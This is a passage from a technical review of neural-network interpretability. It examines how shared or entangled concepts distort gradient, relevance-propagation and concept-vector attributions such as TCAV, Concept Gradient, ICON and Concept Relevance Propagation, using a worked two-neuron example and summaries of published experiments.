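Adding B to a picture of A raises the relevance of neuron 1 from 1 to 1.6 and lowers that of neuron 2 from 0 to −0.6. The output and the gradient stay the same. So the claim is true for single neurons in this layer, where a concept that doesn't matter for the output disturbs the relevances but not the gradient.

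The disturbed relevances are still correct as statements about neurons. With both concepts present, setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the output by 1.6, from 1 to −0.6, and setting neuron 2 to zero raises it by 0.6. The relevances match these effects exactly. The mistake comes from reading neuron 1 as "concept A" when 0.6 of its activation is due to B.

Changing the axes removes the disturbance. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to B and parallel to the gradient. With the gradient as c, the relevance along this direction is 1 whether or not B is present, and the relevance along B's direction is always zero. Chormai and colleagues have a method for learning relevant directions from data, but finding them requires more than a single neuron's score.

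Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, found the same pattern of cancelling scores in small networks. They trained four networks to output the absolute values of six numbers, most of which were usually zero. An exact solution needs twelve hidden neurons, one for the positive and one for the negative side of each number. The four networks had twelve, ten, eight and six hidden neurons.

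Hamblin and colleagues then set one input at a time to 1 or −1 and computed gradient times activation at the hidden layer for every output. With twelve neurons, an input produced positive scores for its own output and zero for the other five. With fewer neurons, it also produced large positive and negative scores for unrelated outputs. These roughly cancelled, and the correct output was still the highest. This corresponds to the row for B alone, where the output is zero and the relevances are 0.6 and −0.6.

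They didn't compute plain gradients, but the result is easy to predict. Only fixed weights connect the hidden layer to an output's total, so the gradient of that total with respect to the hidden layer would be the same for all twelve inputs. It would be free of the interference but useless for telling which input was on.

Cancelling scores can also come from inhibition that the task itself requires. Hamblin and colleagues trained similar networks on exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Even a network with enough neurons to keep everything separate needs inhibition for this task. One neuron detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the second cancels the first. In a larger network whose concepts are unknown, a pair of scores like (1.6, −0.6) could come from either shared neurons or required inhibition.

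### From the neurons back to the inputs

Most saliency maps score inputs, so it matters whether the disturbance reaches them. Suppose the network has one input for A and one for B, both equal to 1. Neuron 1 receives A + 0.6B, neuron 2 receives 0.8B, and both apply a ReLU.

Under the basic rule, neuron 1 passes 1 of its 1.6 units of relevance to A and 0.6 to B. Neuron 2 passes its −0.6 to B, so B ends up with 0 and A gets the whole output. The input gradient is also 1 for A and 0 for B, by the same cancellation. At the inputs, then, the shared neuron disturbs the basic rule's relevance no more than it disturbs the gradient.

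Rules that change the balance between positive and negative terms do have trouble. Applying the same rule at both layers gives these scores:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Basic rule, or gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Z-plus rule | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0.6 |

The z-plus rule ignores the negative weight of neuron 2, so neuron 1 gets all the relevance and divides it between A and B in the ratio 1 to 0.6. More than a third goes to B, which has no effect on the output. The sum is still 1, so checking conservation doesn't reveal the error. B changes both a and c in the formula, and the ratio of relevance to activation in neuron 1 falls from 1 with A alone to 0.625 with both.

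Guided backpropagation makes the same kind of mistake, although it is a modified gradient. It sets the negative derivative arriving at neuron 2 to zero, which leaves B with 0.6 from neuron 1. At the inputs, methods differ in whether they keep the cancelling term or discard or weaken it, and both groups include gradient and relevance methods.

The cancellation also fails if an explanation goes through only one neuron. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) object that an ordinary map superimposes many processes inside the network. A map may show that a bird's head mattered but not whether its colour or its shape did. Their method sets the relevance of all but the chosen channels to zero during the backward pass, which produces a separate map for a channel that responds to, say, red spots.

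In the two-concept network, the relevance map for neuron 1 alone assigns 1 to A and 0.6 to B. It correctly shows what activated the neuron, but it is misleading as a map of "concept A" because it omits the part of the network that cancels B. A gradient through neuron 1 alone has the same fault, with derivatives of 1 and 0.6, so switching from relevance to gradients wouldn't help.

Achtibat and colleagues interpret a channel by looking at the images in which it has the highest relevance. Here, those images would contain both concepts, since neuron 1 has a relevance of 1.6 in them, compared with 1 for A alone and 0.6 for B alone. A person studying the images might conclude that the neuron detects the combination.

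The usual scores for text models avoid part of this problem. Each word enters the model as an embedding, a vector that represents it, and *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes gradient times input as the dot product of that vector with its gradient. The dot product adds up the scores of all the coordinates, so opposite disturbances such as +0.6 and −0.6 cancel in the word's total. Shared coordinates are therefore a reason to be careful with the scores of individual coordinates, but much less so with the score for a whole word.

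### When another concept changes the gradient

In the example so far, the gradient at the two neurons is constant because only a weighted sum follows them. Most layers have nonlinear steps above them, and a second concept can change the gradient by changing the derivatives of those steps.

For f = ReLU(a − b) with a = 1, the gradient is (1, −1) at b = 0.9 and (0, 0) at b = 1.1. A small change in b therefore removes all sensitivity to a. The zero gradient can be defended because the output no longer responds to small changes in a, but the score for a still depends on b.

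Sharing a neuron can cause such a switch. Suppose the two-concept network has an extra unit that computes ReLU(n₁ − 1.2), where n₁ is the activation of neuron 1, and adds half of the result to the output. With A alone, n₁ is 1 and the unit is off. Adding B raises n₁ to 1.6 and turns the unit on. The output rises from 1 to 1.2, but the derivative for A rises from 1 to 1.5, and the derivative for B from 0 to 0.3. The relevance of neuron 1 rises even more, from 1 to 2.4, because it is the activation multiplied by the derivative, and both have grown.

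This suggests a more careful claim, that under the basic rule relevance should usually be less stable than the gradient, because relevance includes any disturbance of the gradient and adds one from the activation. However, the two disturbances can offset each other, as in normalisation layers.

In a simple example, a normalisation layer divides the activations by the length of their vector, and the output is the first neuron's normalised value. A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), so they share no neurons. With A alone, the output is 1 and its derivative with respect to the first neuron is zero, since making the vector longer doesn't change its normalised value. Adding B lowers the output to 0.71 and raises the derivative to 0.35. A relevance rule that treats the divisor as a constant, as AttnLRP does, assigns the whole output to the first neuron in both cases, 1 and then 0.71. Transformers use normalisation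 layers throughout, so B can disturb the gradient for A even when they share no neurons, and a relevance rule can be steadier than the gradient.

### Stable scores and absent concepts

The gradient's stability in the two-concept example is also a drawback. In a picture of A alone, neuron 2 is inactive and contributes nothing. Relevance correctly gives it zero, but the gradient gives it −0.75, the same as when it is cancelling B. Neuron 2 acts as a suppressor, a feature that is useful only for removing a disturbance from another feature. Its nonzero gradient shows only that the network would use it if B appeared.

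The same goes for the concepts. In a picture of B alone, the output is 0, but the input gradient for A is still 1 even though A is absent. Gradient times input gives A zero. This difference matters to a user who wants to know why the network responded to this picture.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) observed something like this in image classifiers. Each training image had a block with a digit that indicated the class and an empty "null" block that carried no information about the class. The input gradients of two standard networks, a ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected one, highlighted both the digit and the null block in every image. When the digit was instead always in the top block, the gradients highlighted only that block. A plausible explanation is that the networks had learned to detect digits in both places, and that the gradient marks where evidence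 could appear as well as where it does.

The activation can even help to separate two concepts in a shared neuron, although it is a disturbance when one looks for only one of them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) examines single channels that detect different concepts in images of different classes. To tell the concepts apart, it uses gradient times input to compute how much each channel in the preceding layer contributes to the shared channel, and averages the results over the images of a class. If only one convolution separates the two layers, the gradient of the channel's total consists of fixed weights and is the same for every class, so all the information that distinguishes the concepts comes from the activations.

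Entanglement can also make gradients misleading when researchers use them to study concepts rather than neurons. Researchers often have to learn a concept's direction from examples, and that direction can point partly along another concept's. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that this produced a misleadingly high sensitivity to "red".

### How large the effect is in trained networks

B can disturb the relevance of A only if both are in the same picture. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that superposition favours concepts that rarely occur together, such as a beak and a car mirror. If so, most pictures of birds contain no car mirror to raise the relevance of the shared channel. The disturbance should be more common in street scenes and other pictures with many objects.

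Hamblin and colleagues looked for signs of superposition in InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each of 20 random neurons in every layer, they collected the images that activated it most and the images that produced the largest total of positive and negative scores in the preceding layer. The neurons shared almost none of their most activating images but many more of their high-scoring ones, especially in deep layers. Superposition would explain this, because an image whose concepts interfere should excite and inhibit many neurons at once.

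The overlap may have a simpler explanation, though. Gradient times activation grows with the activation, so an image that strongly activates the whole preceding layer would produce large scores for many neurons even without any sharing. The overlap is therefore consistent with disturbed relevances but does not measure them.

The experiments of Dreyer and colleagues allow a rough comparison between relevance and plain gradients. For 100 predictions per model, they switched off channels from the most to the least important according to each method and measured how fast the output changed. In the segmentation network DeepLabV3+, the gradient ranking scored 3.66, compared with 3.24 for the epsilon rule, 2.78 for gamma and 2.52 for z-plus (higher is better). In the object detector YOLOv6, the gradient ranking scored lowest, at 1.09 compared with 1.45, 1.34 and 1.20. These scores don't directly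 test whether shared neurons disturb gradients less, because nobody measured how entangled the channels were, but they show no general advantage for gradients.

Dreyer and colleagues also measured how much a channel's score varied among predictions of the same class. Gradients leave out the activation, so they should have varied least if activations from other concepts were the main source of variation. But they varied more than gamma and z-plus scores in all four networks. Compared with epsilon-rule scores, they varied less in the two segmentation networks and more in the two detectors. Each channel's maximum activation varied least. These results count against the idea that removing the activation from a score makes it stable. The steadier scores aren't necessarily better, since z-plus scores may be steady because they hardly depend on the output.

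Chormai and colleagues report contrary evidence. They kept only the most relevant direction in a layer, made a map from it and removed the highlighted patches from the image. This map predicted the drop in the output better than the full map did in only two of the six combinations of network and attribution method, and in one of those two the difference was well within the error. They suggest that the improvement occurred because inhibitory signals in the activations had been hiding mildly relevant features, which would fit the −0.6 in the example.

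In a related case from language models, a gradient-based score tended to select slightly more entangled features than correlation did. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features that are rarely active. To find the feature for a concept, it trained a classifier to detect the concept in the model's last layer and chose the feature with the highest average gradient times activation for that classifier's logit. Changing the activation of this feature generally affected the classifier much more than changing that of a feature chosen by correlation with the concept. But the features chosen by gradient times activation also tended to be slightly less selective, and their effects on different concepts slightly less independent. The paper attributes this to the score selecting for a large effect and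 not for the absence of other concepts. The result shows that a feature with a large effect can still be entangled, but it doesn't compare gradients with relevance, because the score combines gradient and activation.

### Entanglement and disagreement between methods

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, propose that entanglement harms both gradient-based and propagation-based methods, because both may fail to separate the inputs' importance as they work backward through the network. They started from an earlier finding that attention weights became more faithful explanations when training kept a network's internal representations apart.

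They use "entanglement" in a different sense. In the recurrent networks they had in mind, the hidden states for different words in a sentence are often very similar, so that each represents the whole sentence more than its own word. This problem and the sharing of neurons between concepts can each occur without the other.

In the experiment, they trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, and a recurrent network with attention on four text classification tasks. Two tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB and SST), one was to separate subjective from objective sentences (SUBJ), and one was to sort questions by type (TREC). They trained each model normally and with one of two penalties. The conicity penalty discourages hidden states from pointing in the same direction as their average. The tying penalty keeps each word's hidden state close to the word's original embedding.

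For each model, Jukić and colleagues compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and a variant of each that estimates Shapley values, which average an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. They measured agreement between these four attribution methods by the Pearson correlation between the word scores. Earlier studies had compared word rankings, but many words have scores close to zero, so their order means little. In one illustration, two methods both give most of the weight to "great" and have a Pearson correlation of 0.99, but their rank correlation is −0.43.

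The table gives the average over all pairs of methods and five training runs:

| Model and task | No penalty | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, SUBJ | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Recurrent, TREC | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent, IMDB | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| DistilBERT, SUBJ | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT, SST | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
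| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying increased agreement in all eight cases, often by a lot. Conicity increased it in five and reduced it slightly or moderately in three. The F1 score, a measure of classification quality, never fell by more than three points, so the models still worked.

This is good evidence that how a network is trained affects how far attribution methods agree. It is much weaker evidence about entanglement, and it doesn't show whether shared neurons disturb gradients less. Before the penalties, most of the disagreement in the recurrent model was between the two families. DeepLIFT and its Shapley variant correlated at 1.00 on every task, whereas DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients correlated at between 0.33 and 0.64. Agreement would have risen if the penalties had corrected both families, but also if they had corrected only DeepLIFT and left the gradient-based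 methods as they were.

The choice of methods limits the comparison too. None of the four is a plain gradient or an LRP rule, and Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, so even the gradient-based methods here include the factor that supposedly causes the extra disturbance. Higher agreement might also come from shared errors. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for word importance and that they can't verify their assumption that most methods come close to the true importance.

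Shared neurons alone don't make these methods disagree. In the two-concept network, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline all assign 1 to A and 0 to B, because both neurons stay active between the baseline and the input. The methods disagree only when the network has nonlinear steps that they treat differently. Tying may have reduced the effect of such steps by making each hidden state depend less on the other words. That would simplify the function whether or not any concepts shared neurons.

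Jukić and colleagues also found that the methods agreed less on easy sentences, which the model had classified correctly throughout training, than on ambiguous ones. Without a penalty, the correlations were 0.24–0.34 for easy sentences and 0.36–0.50 for ambiguous ones. Tying raised them to 0.48–0.57 and 0.59–0.74, but the gap remained on every task. They suspect that easy sentences contain so much corroborating evidence that small changes hardly affect the prediction. If so, redundancy rather than entanglement would be the cause of this part of the disagreement.

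## Sensitivity along overlapping concept directions

Researchers score a concept such as "striped" by combining the gradient of a logit at some layer with a concept direction, usually learned from examples. Overlap between concepts can distort the learned direction, and therefore the score, even if the gradient is correct.

The best-known method of this kind is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2018. To test whether stripes matter for an image classifier's "tiger" logit, one runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and records the activations in one layer. One then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to this linear classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side. According to *Explaining Explainability*,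 these linear classifiers are typically right 80–95% of the time.

The next step is to compute, for each picture x of a tiger, the derivative of the logit along the vector v:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v,

where a is the layer's activation vector for x and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the logit. S(x) is how fast the logit changes as the activations move in the direction v. The TCAV score is the fraction of tiger pictures for which S(x) is positive, so 90 positive derivatives among 100 pictures give a score of 0.9. A statistical test then compares this score with the scores of vectors learned from random pictures.

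### How the learned vector goes wrong

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, A has direction (1, 0) and B has direction (0.6, 0.8). The gradient is (1, −0.75), so the derivative is 1 along A and 0 along B.

Suppose a researcher doesn't know the direction of B and estimates it as the difference between the mean activations of pictures with and without B, a common alternative to training a classifier. If A appears in 70% of the pictures with B and in 20% of the others, the two means are B + 0.7A and 0.2A. Their difference is B + 0.5A, or (1.1, 0.8), and the derivative along it is 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. Half the effect of A is therefore wrongly attributed to B, because the estimated direction includes part of A, even though the gradient is exact.

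TCAV makes this error harder to notice because it counts only the signs of the directional derivatives. The gradient in this network is the same for every picture, so B + 0.5A and B + 0.01A both score 1. The significance test is unlikely to catch the error, since the vector will tilt towards A every time it is learned from similar pictures.

The vector that best detects a concept can differ from the direction along which the network encodes it, so even a perfect classifier can give a misleading sensitivity. Only B activates neuron 2, so a classifier that uses only neuron 2 detects B without error and ignores A. Its vector is (0, 1), and the derivative along that vector is −0.75, as if B lowered the output. But adding B to a picture never moves the activations along (0, 1). Moving along (0, 1) means adding 1.25 units of B and removing 0.75 units of A, and removing A lowers the output.

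| Vector used for B | Where it comes from | Derivative | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | True direction | 0 | 0 |
| (1.1, 0.8) | Difference of means, A correlated with B | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | Perfect linear classifier | −0.75 | 0 |

(A derivative of exactly zero doesn't count as positive, so TCAV gives the same score for no effect as for a negative one.)

### Red triangles and skin lesions

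*Explaining Explainability* calls a CAV entangled with a second concept if every image containing that concept scores higher along the vector than every image without it. The experiments use a looser measure, the cosine similarity between CAVs.

The paper tests the effect on Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple objects that vary in colour, shape, texture and other properties. It compares networks trained on three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. In the second, every red object is a triangle, and in the third, red and triangle always occur together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity in the first network and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

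The small similarity was enough to change the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers of the first network. In the second network, "red" had a high score too, although the class label doesn't depend on colour. According to the paper, this score is misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably wasn't using red.

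That inference is plausible, but the accuracy figure doesn't prove it. In the second dataset, red is evidence for a triangle. A network could give red some weight in its logit and still classify every striped triangle correctly. Pictures of striped red squares would be a better test, since a network that uses red should sometimes mistake them for the class.

CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarity to each other. The vector for "red" therefore also encodes "not blue" and "not green", and a high score for it could reflect any of the three.

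The choice of negative examples also matters. *Explaining Explainability* trained a network to detect melanoma and learned CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random skin images as negatives, the classifiers for these features were only 50–65% accurate. With images without the feature as negatives, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but concepts with opposite meanings now often had the most similar vectors. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other concept. The paper suggests that the shared negative set may be the cause, which is plausible because both vectors then point from "no vascular structures" to "some vascular structures".

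The TCAV scores were high for irregular features in the malignant class, as a doctor would expect, and many agreed across layers. The paper nevertheless concludes that neither set of medical CAVs can give meaningful scores. A plausible score is therefore poor evidence that a CAV represents the concept it is labeled with.

A concept's measured influence can also differ between layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, linear classifiers detected "striped" with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. Yet the concept showed a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" only in a late layer, while results from earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. The paper proves that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear function and one that is periodic along the first vector. Real networks are unlikely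 to meet this condition, so the test measures a somewhat different version of the concept in each layer.

### Making the vectors orthogonal

If correlated examples tilt the vectors towards each other, one remedy is to push them apart. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) does this for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often occur together there, in pictures of men, and their CAVs point in similar directions. The CAVs for "mustache" and "makeup" point in roughly opposite directions. Across all the attributes, the CAV similarities form two large blocks, one of attributes common in pictures of men and one of attributes common in pictures of women, much like the correlations in the data.

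Their starting vectors, called Pattern-CAVs, point along the difference of means. They then train all the vectors together to minimise

L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

Here L_CAV measures how well the vectors fit their own concepts, the rows of C are the vectors, and I is the identity matrix. When every vector has length 1, the entries of CCᵀ are the cosine similarities between the vectors, so the second term is the sum of the squared similarities between different concepts. The weight α sets how much orthogonality counts. A variant gives chosen pairs of concepts extra weight. The method needs a layer with many more neurons than there are concepts, since otherwise there isn't room for all the vectors to be orthogonal.

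The vectors became almost or completely orthogonal within 300 passes over the data in VGG16 and ResNet18, on CelebA and on synthetic pictures of birds. To measure how well the vectors still detected their concepts, Erogullari and colleagues used the AUROC, the probability that a picture with the concept has a higher reading than one without it. In most experiments the average AUROC rose at first and then settled slightly below its initial level. When training started from random vectors, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 could give full orthogonality and a higher AUROC than no penalty, whereas larger values reduced the AUROC drastically.

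The average hides differences between concepts. In VGG16, the AUROC improved most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young", while "black hair" hardly changed. A user who cares about one concept should therefore check that concept's accuracy.

Erogullari and colleagues also made heat maps by applying layer-wise relevance propagation to the dot product of the activations with a CAV. With the original vectors, the map for "blond hair" showed negative relevance on neckties, and the map for "necktie" showed it on blond hair. After orthogonalisation, most of this negative relevance was gone and the maps still highlighted the right regions. Erogullari and colleagues interpret the earlier maps as signs that the model uses one concept to infer the absence of the other. However, the network was the same for both sets of maps, and only the vectors changed. The negative relevance therefore reflects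 how they measured the concepts more than how the classifier uses them.

A test with an artificial shortcut gives stronger evidence because it measures predictions. In the training set, 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others had an added timestamp. Half of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without one also had an added white box. The network learned to use the timestamp, and its accuracy fell when every test picture had one. Removing the activations along the original timestamp vector improved this accuracy slightly but substantially reduced accuracy on clean pictures, because it removed other information. When the activations along the orthogonalised vector were removed instead, the network did well on both sets. The heat map for the orthogonalised vector also had a larger share of its relevance on the timestamp, whereas the map for the original vector highlighted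 the box as well.

Orthogonalisation can help when the overlap comes from correlated examples, as the pattern of similarities in CelebA suggests it does there, but it is the wrong correction when the network itself encodes two concepts along overlapping directions. In the two-neuron network, keeping A at (1, 0) and making B orthogonal to it gives (0, 1), the vector that wrongly suggests a negative effect. Cosine similarity alone doesn't show where the overlap comes from.

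### Detecting a concept and changing it

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tests whether methods that detect concepts separately can also be used to change them separately. It uses 382,459 generated training sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Repeating sentences that are both positive and about science raises the correlation between these two properties to any chosen level. The test sentences have no such built-in correlation. The language models are Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

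The paper compares linear classifiers (probes) with several kinds of sparse autoencoder. For each concept, it uses the single autoencoder feature, or the probe output, that correlates best with the label. Probes did clearly better than autoencoders up to a correlation of 0.9 between the two concepts in the training data, although probe performance began to decline beyond 0.5. One type of autoencoder, trained on differences between pairs of sentences, remained stable even at a correlation of 1. Most autoencoder features predicted only one concept, but each concept was generally spread over many features, and recovering it well usually took about ten.

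By these measures, the concepts looked well separated. The paper then set the best feature for each concept to five times its maximum activation and recorded how much the log-odds of all the concepts changed, according to probes on the last layer. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the values of the other three concepts. For weakly correlated training data (0.1), the averages were:

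| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. A few features were much more selective, up to 1.01 for Top-K in Pythia-70M. Raising the correlation to 0.9 had no consistent effect. It lowered the Top-K average to 0.53 in Pythia-70M but raised it to 0.67 in Gemma-2-2B, so correlated training data can't be the main cause of the side effects.

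Interactions between features don't explain them either. In the paper's experiments, changing two features at once shifted the log-odds by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). Each feature apparently pushes the activations in a direction that affects several concepts, and these pushes add up.

Earlier work had found that the features that detect a concept in the input rarely control it in the output, so the paper also tested the features chosen by gradient times activation, as described in the previous section. These features had stronger effects, which also added up almost perfectly.

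### Derivatives with respect to a concept

A concept activation vector (CAV) represents a concept with the same vector for every image, but some concepts have no such vector. For example, if the concept is the product of two activations, x₁x₂, then increasing x₁ strengthens the concept when x₂ is positive and weakens it when x₂ is negative.

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace the fixed vector with the gradient of a second network, g, that predicts the concept. In practice they obtain g by fine-tuning a copy of the original model. For one concept, the score is

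(∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖²,

where f is the logit to explain. This estimates how much f changes per unit of the concept, if the activations change by the smallest amount that produces the change in the concept. When f and g are both x₁x₂, the score is 1 at (1, 1) and at (1, −1), as it should be. The derivative along a fixed vector (1, 1) would be 2 at the first point and 0 at the second. If g is linear, the score equals the CAV derivative except for its scale.

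Bai and colleagues offer two ways to score several concepts, either separately or jointly with a matrix pseudo-inverse. Each joint score is the effect of changing one concept while the others stay fixed. In the two-neuron network with activations n₁ and n₂, the amount of A is n₁ − 0.75n₂ and the amount of B is 1.25n₂. Separate scoring gives B an effect of −0.6, for the same reason that the perfect classifier went wrong. Joint scoring correctly gives 1 for A and 0 for B.

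The joint scores can become extreme when two concepts are nearly the same. Bai and colleagues give the example of an output x₀ + x₁ with the concepts c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. The concepts score 1 and about 1.09 separately, but −9 and 10 jointly. The −9 is correct, since raising c₀ by 1 without changing c₁ means raising x₀ by 1 and lowering x₁ by 10, but hardly any real picture would change in this way.

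Bai and colleagues mainly use separate scores because these agreed better with attributes that people had labelled. Their best recall, the share of labelled attributes that appear among the 30 highest-ranked concepts, was 6% higher than the best for CAVs, and their average recall over layers was 30% higher. But agreement with human labels does not establish faithfulness, because a network may ignore an attribute that people consider typical of a class. A score that ranks that attribute highly will then look better than it is.

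The method also depends on f and g using the same information. Suppose a layer encodes a concept twice, and f uses one copy while g uses the other. Their gradients are then perpendicular and the score is zero, even though f responds to the concept. Bai and colleagues therefore recommend using the latest layer from which the concept can still be predicted accurately, because they assume that earlier layers contain more redundant information.

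### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) also assesses all concepts together, but without derivatives. ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome the model predicts. It needs labels for the concepts and the outcome on a set of test examples, typically a few hundred.

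ICON first finds a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the activations that vary together as much as possible. It subtracts this pair from the data and finds the next one, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. Within each pair, ICON ranks the labels by their squared weights and adds them one at a time to a regression that predicts the activation sum. Each label is assigned only the variance that the labels before it didn't explain. The remaining variance counts as unexplained, so the shares in every layer add up to 1.

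For example, suppose an activation encodes only a patient's sex, and body mass index (BMI) has a correlation of 0.5 with sex. Tested alone, BMI explains 25% of the variance. ICON enters sex first, which explains all of the variance, so it attributes none to BMI.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON and seven other methods on 90 small networks trained on synthetic images, for which they could compute the true importance of every concept by intervening on the process that generated the images. On an error scale from 0 (exact) to 1, ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the logit, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of the other methods. At the logit itself, a standard regression measure was slightly better than ICON, at 0.14 compared with 0.15. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant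 ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's scores for them grew by a factor of at most 1.2. Probe and CAV scores aren't shares of variance, though, so part of their error reflects the difference in scale.

In a skin-cancer experiment, they audited a classifier with pictures containing an artificial microscope lens that was absent from its training pictures. The correlation between the lens and melanoma in the audit data ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. Across this range, ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the probe assigned it up to 12%. When they trained other classifiers with the lens in up to 90% of melanoma pictures, the importance ICON assigned to the lens at the logits rose to 43%.

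ICON's shares describe what a layer encodes, not what the later layers use. In the two-neuron network, B would get a share of the layer's variance because it changes both activations, but no share of the output's variance. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept from layer to layer. The microscope lens was visible in the early layers of the clean classifier too, but disappeared before the output.

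ICON assumes that the network encodes the concepts linearly, and it can't find concepts that nobody labelled. In a model that predicts age from brain scans, about 22% of the variance of the prediction remained unexplained. ICON can't determine whether this is due to a missing concept or a nonlinear encoding.

Its rule for shared variance is also a convention. Suppose an activation is a weighted sum of sex and BMI, with nearly equal weights, and the two again have a correlation of 0.5. The concept with the slightly larger weight gets about 75% of the variance, and the other gets 25%. A tiny change in the weights would reverse the shares. This rule reduces false alarms about concepts merely correlated with an important one, but it can also understate a concept the model uses, especially one strongly correlated with the outcome.

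Rane and colleagues therefore treat the scores as hypotheses to test. In a model that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, ICON attributed the final layer mainly to sex. When they retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

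## Separating concepts before attributing a prediction to them

A saliency map gives each pixel a single score, although the pixel affects the prediction through many hidden units. If every path from the input to the logit f passes through a layer with units hₖ, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂xₚ = Σₖ (∂f/∂hₖ) · (∂hₖ/∂xₚ)

for pixel p. Each unit contributes one term, and the map shows only the total. A score of 0.5 could be 0.5 from a unit for "red", or 2 from "red" and −1.5 from a unit for "round". Relevance maps have the same structure, because each unit passes its relevance back to the pixels independently of the others.

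Achtibat and colleagues describe an age classifier whose maps highlighted the eyes in three faces. Maps for single channels suggested a different reason for each prediction: large irises for "3–7", visible whites and eyebrows for "25–32", and wrinkles for "60+".

Recovering such reasons requires computing the terms before adding them up, which means first deciding what counts as one concept. A concept could be a channel, a group of directions, part of a neuron or a feature that a second network has learned.

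### One channel at a time

Achtibat and colleagues compute these channel maps with Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which takes an image, a class and a set of channels and adds a mask to the basic LRP rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ,

where mⱼ is 1 for units in the chosen channels and 0 for the rest. The output is a heat map for those channels. If the propagation rules conserve relevance, its sum is the share of the logit that passed through them.

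These sums can change the interpretation of a map. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map was brightest at the head. But the channel that responded to the dotted texture on the bird's body had the largest total, presumably because its relevance covered a larger area.

The same mask can be applied to gradients. In a ReLU network under the basic rule, the CRP map for unit k is xₚ · (∂f/∂hₖ) · (∂hₖ/∂xₚ), which is one term of the sum above multiplied by the pixel value. Relevance therefore has no advantage over gradients in separating channels.

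Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps people understand a model. They fine-tuned two image classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture. For each explanation method, 25 participants recruited online saw explanations for pictures with the border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. The table shows the results for CRP and two of the four other methods. Grad-CAM weights the channels of a late layer by their average gradients.

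| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the Integrated Gradients maps were nearly useless for this task. Yet people who saw them were the most confident, at about 77%, and rated them among the clearest. CRP received the lowest clarity ratings.

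The study is good evidence that a familiar-looking heat map can give people unjustified confidence. It is weaker evidence that channel maps help, because the CRP group also saw example images for each channel, and the examples alone may have helped. Participants also knew which artefact to look for, which a person auditing a real model usually wouldn't.

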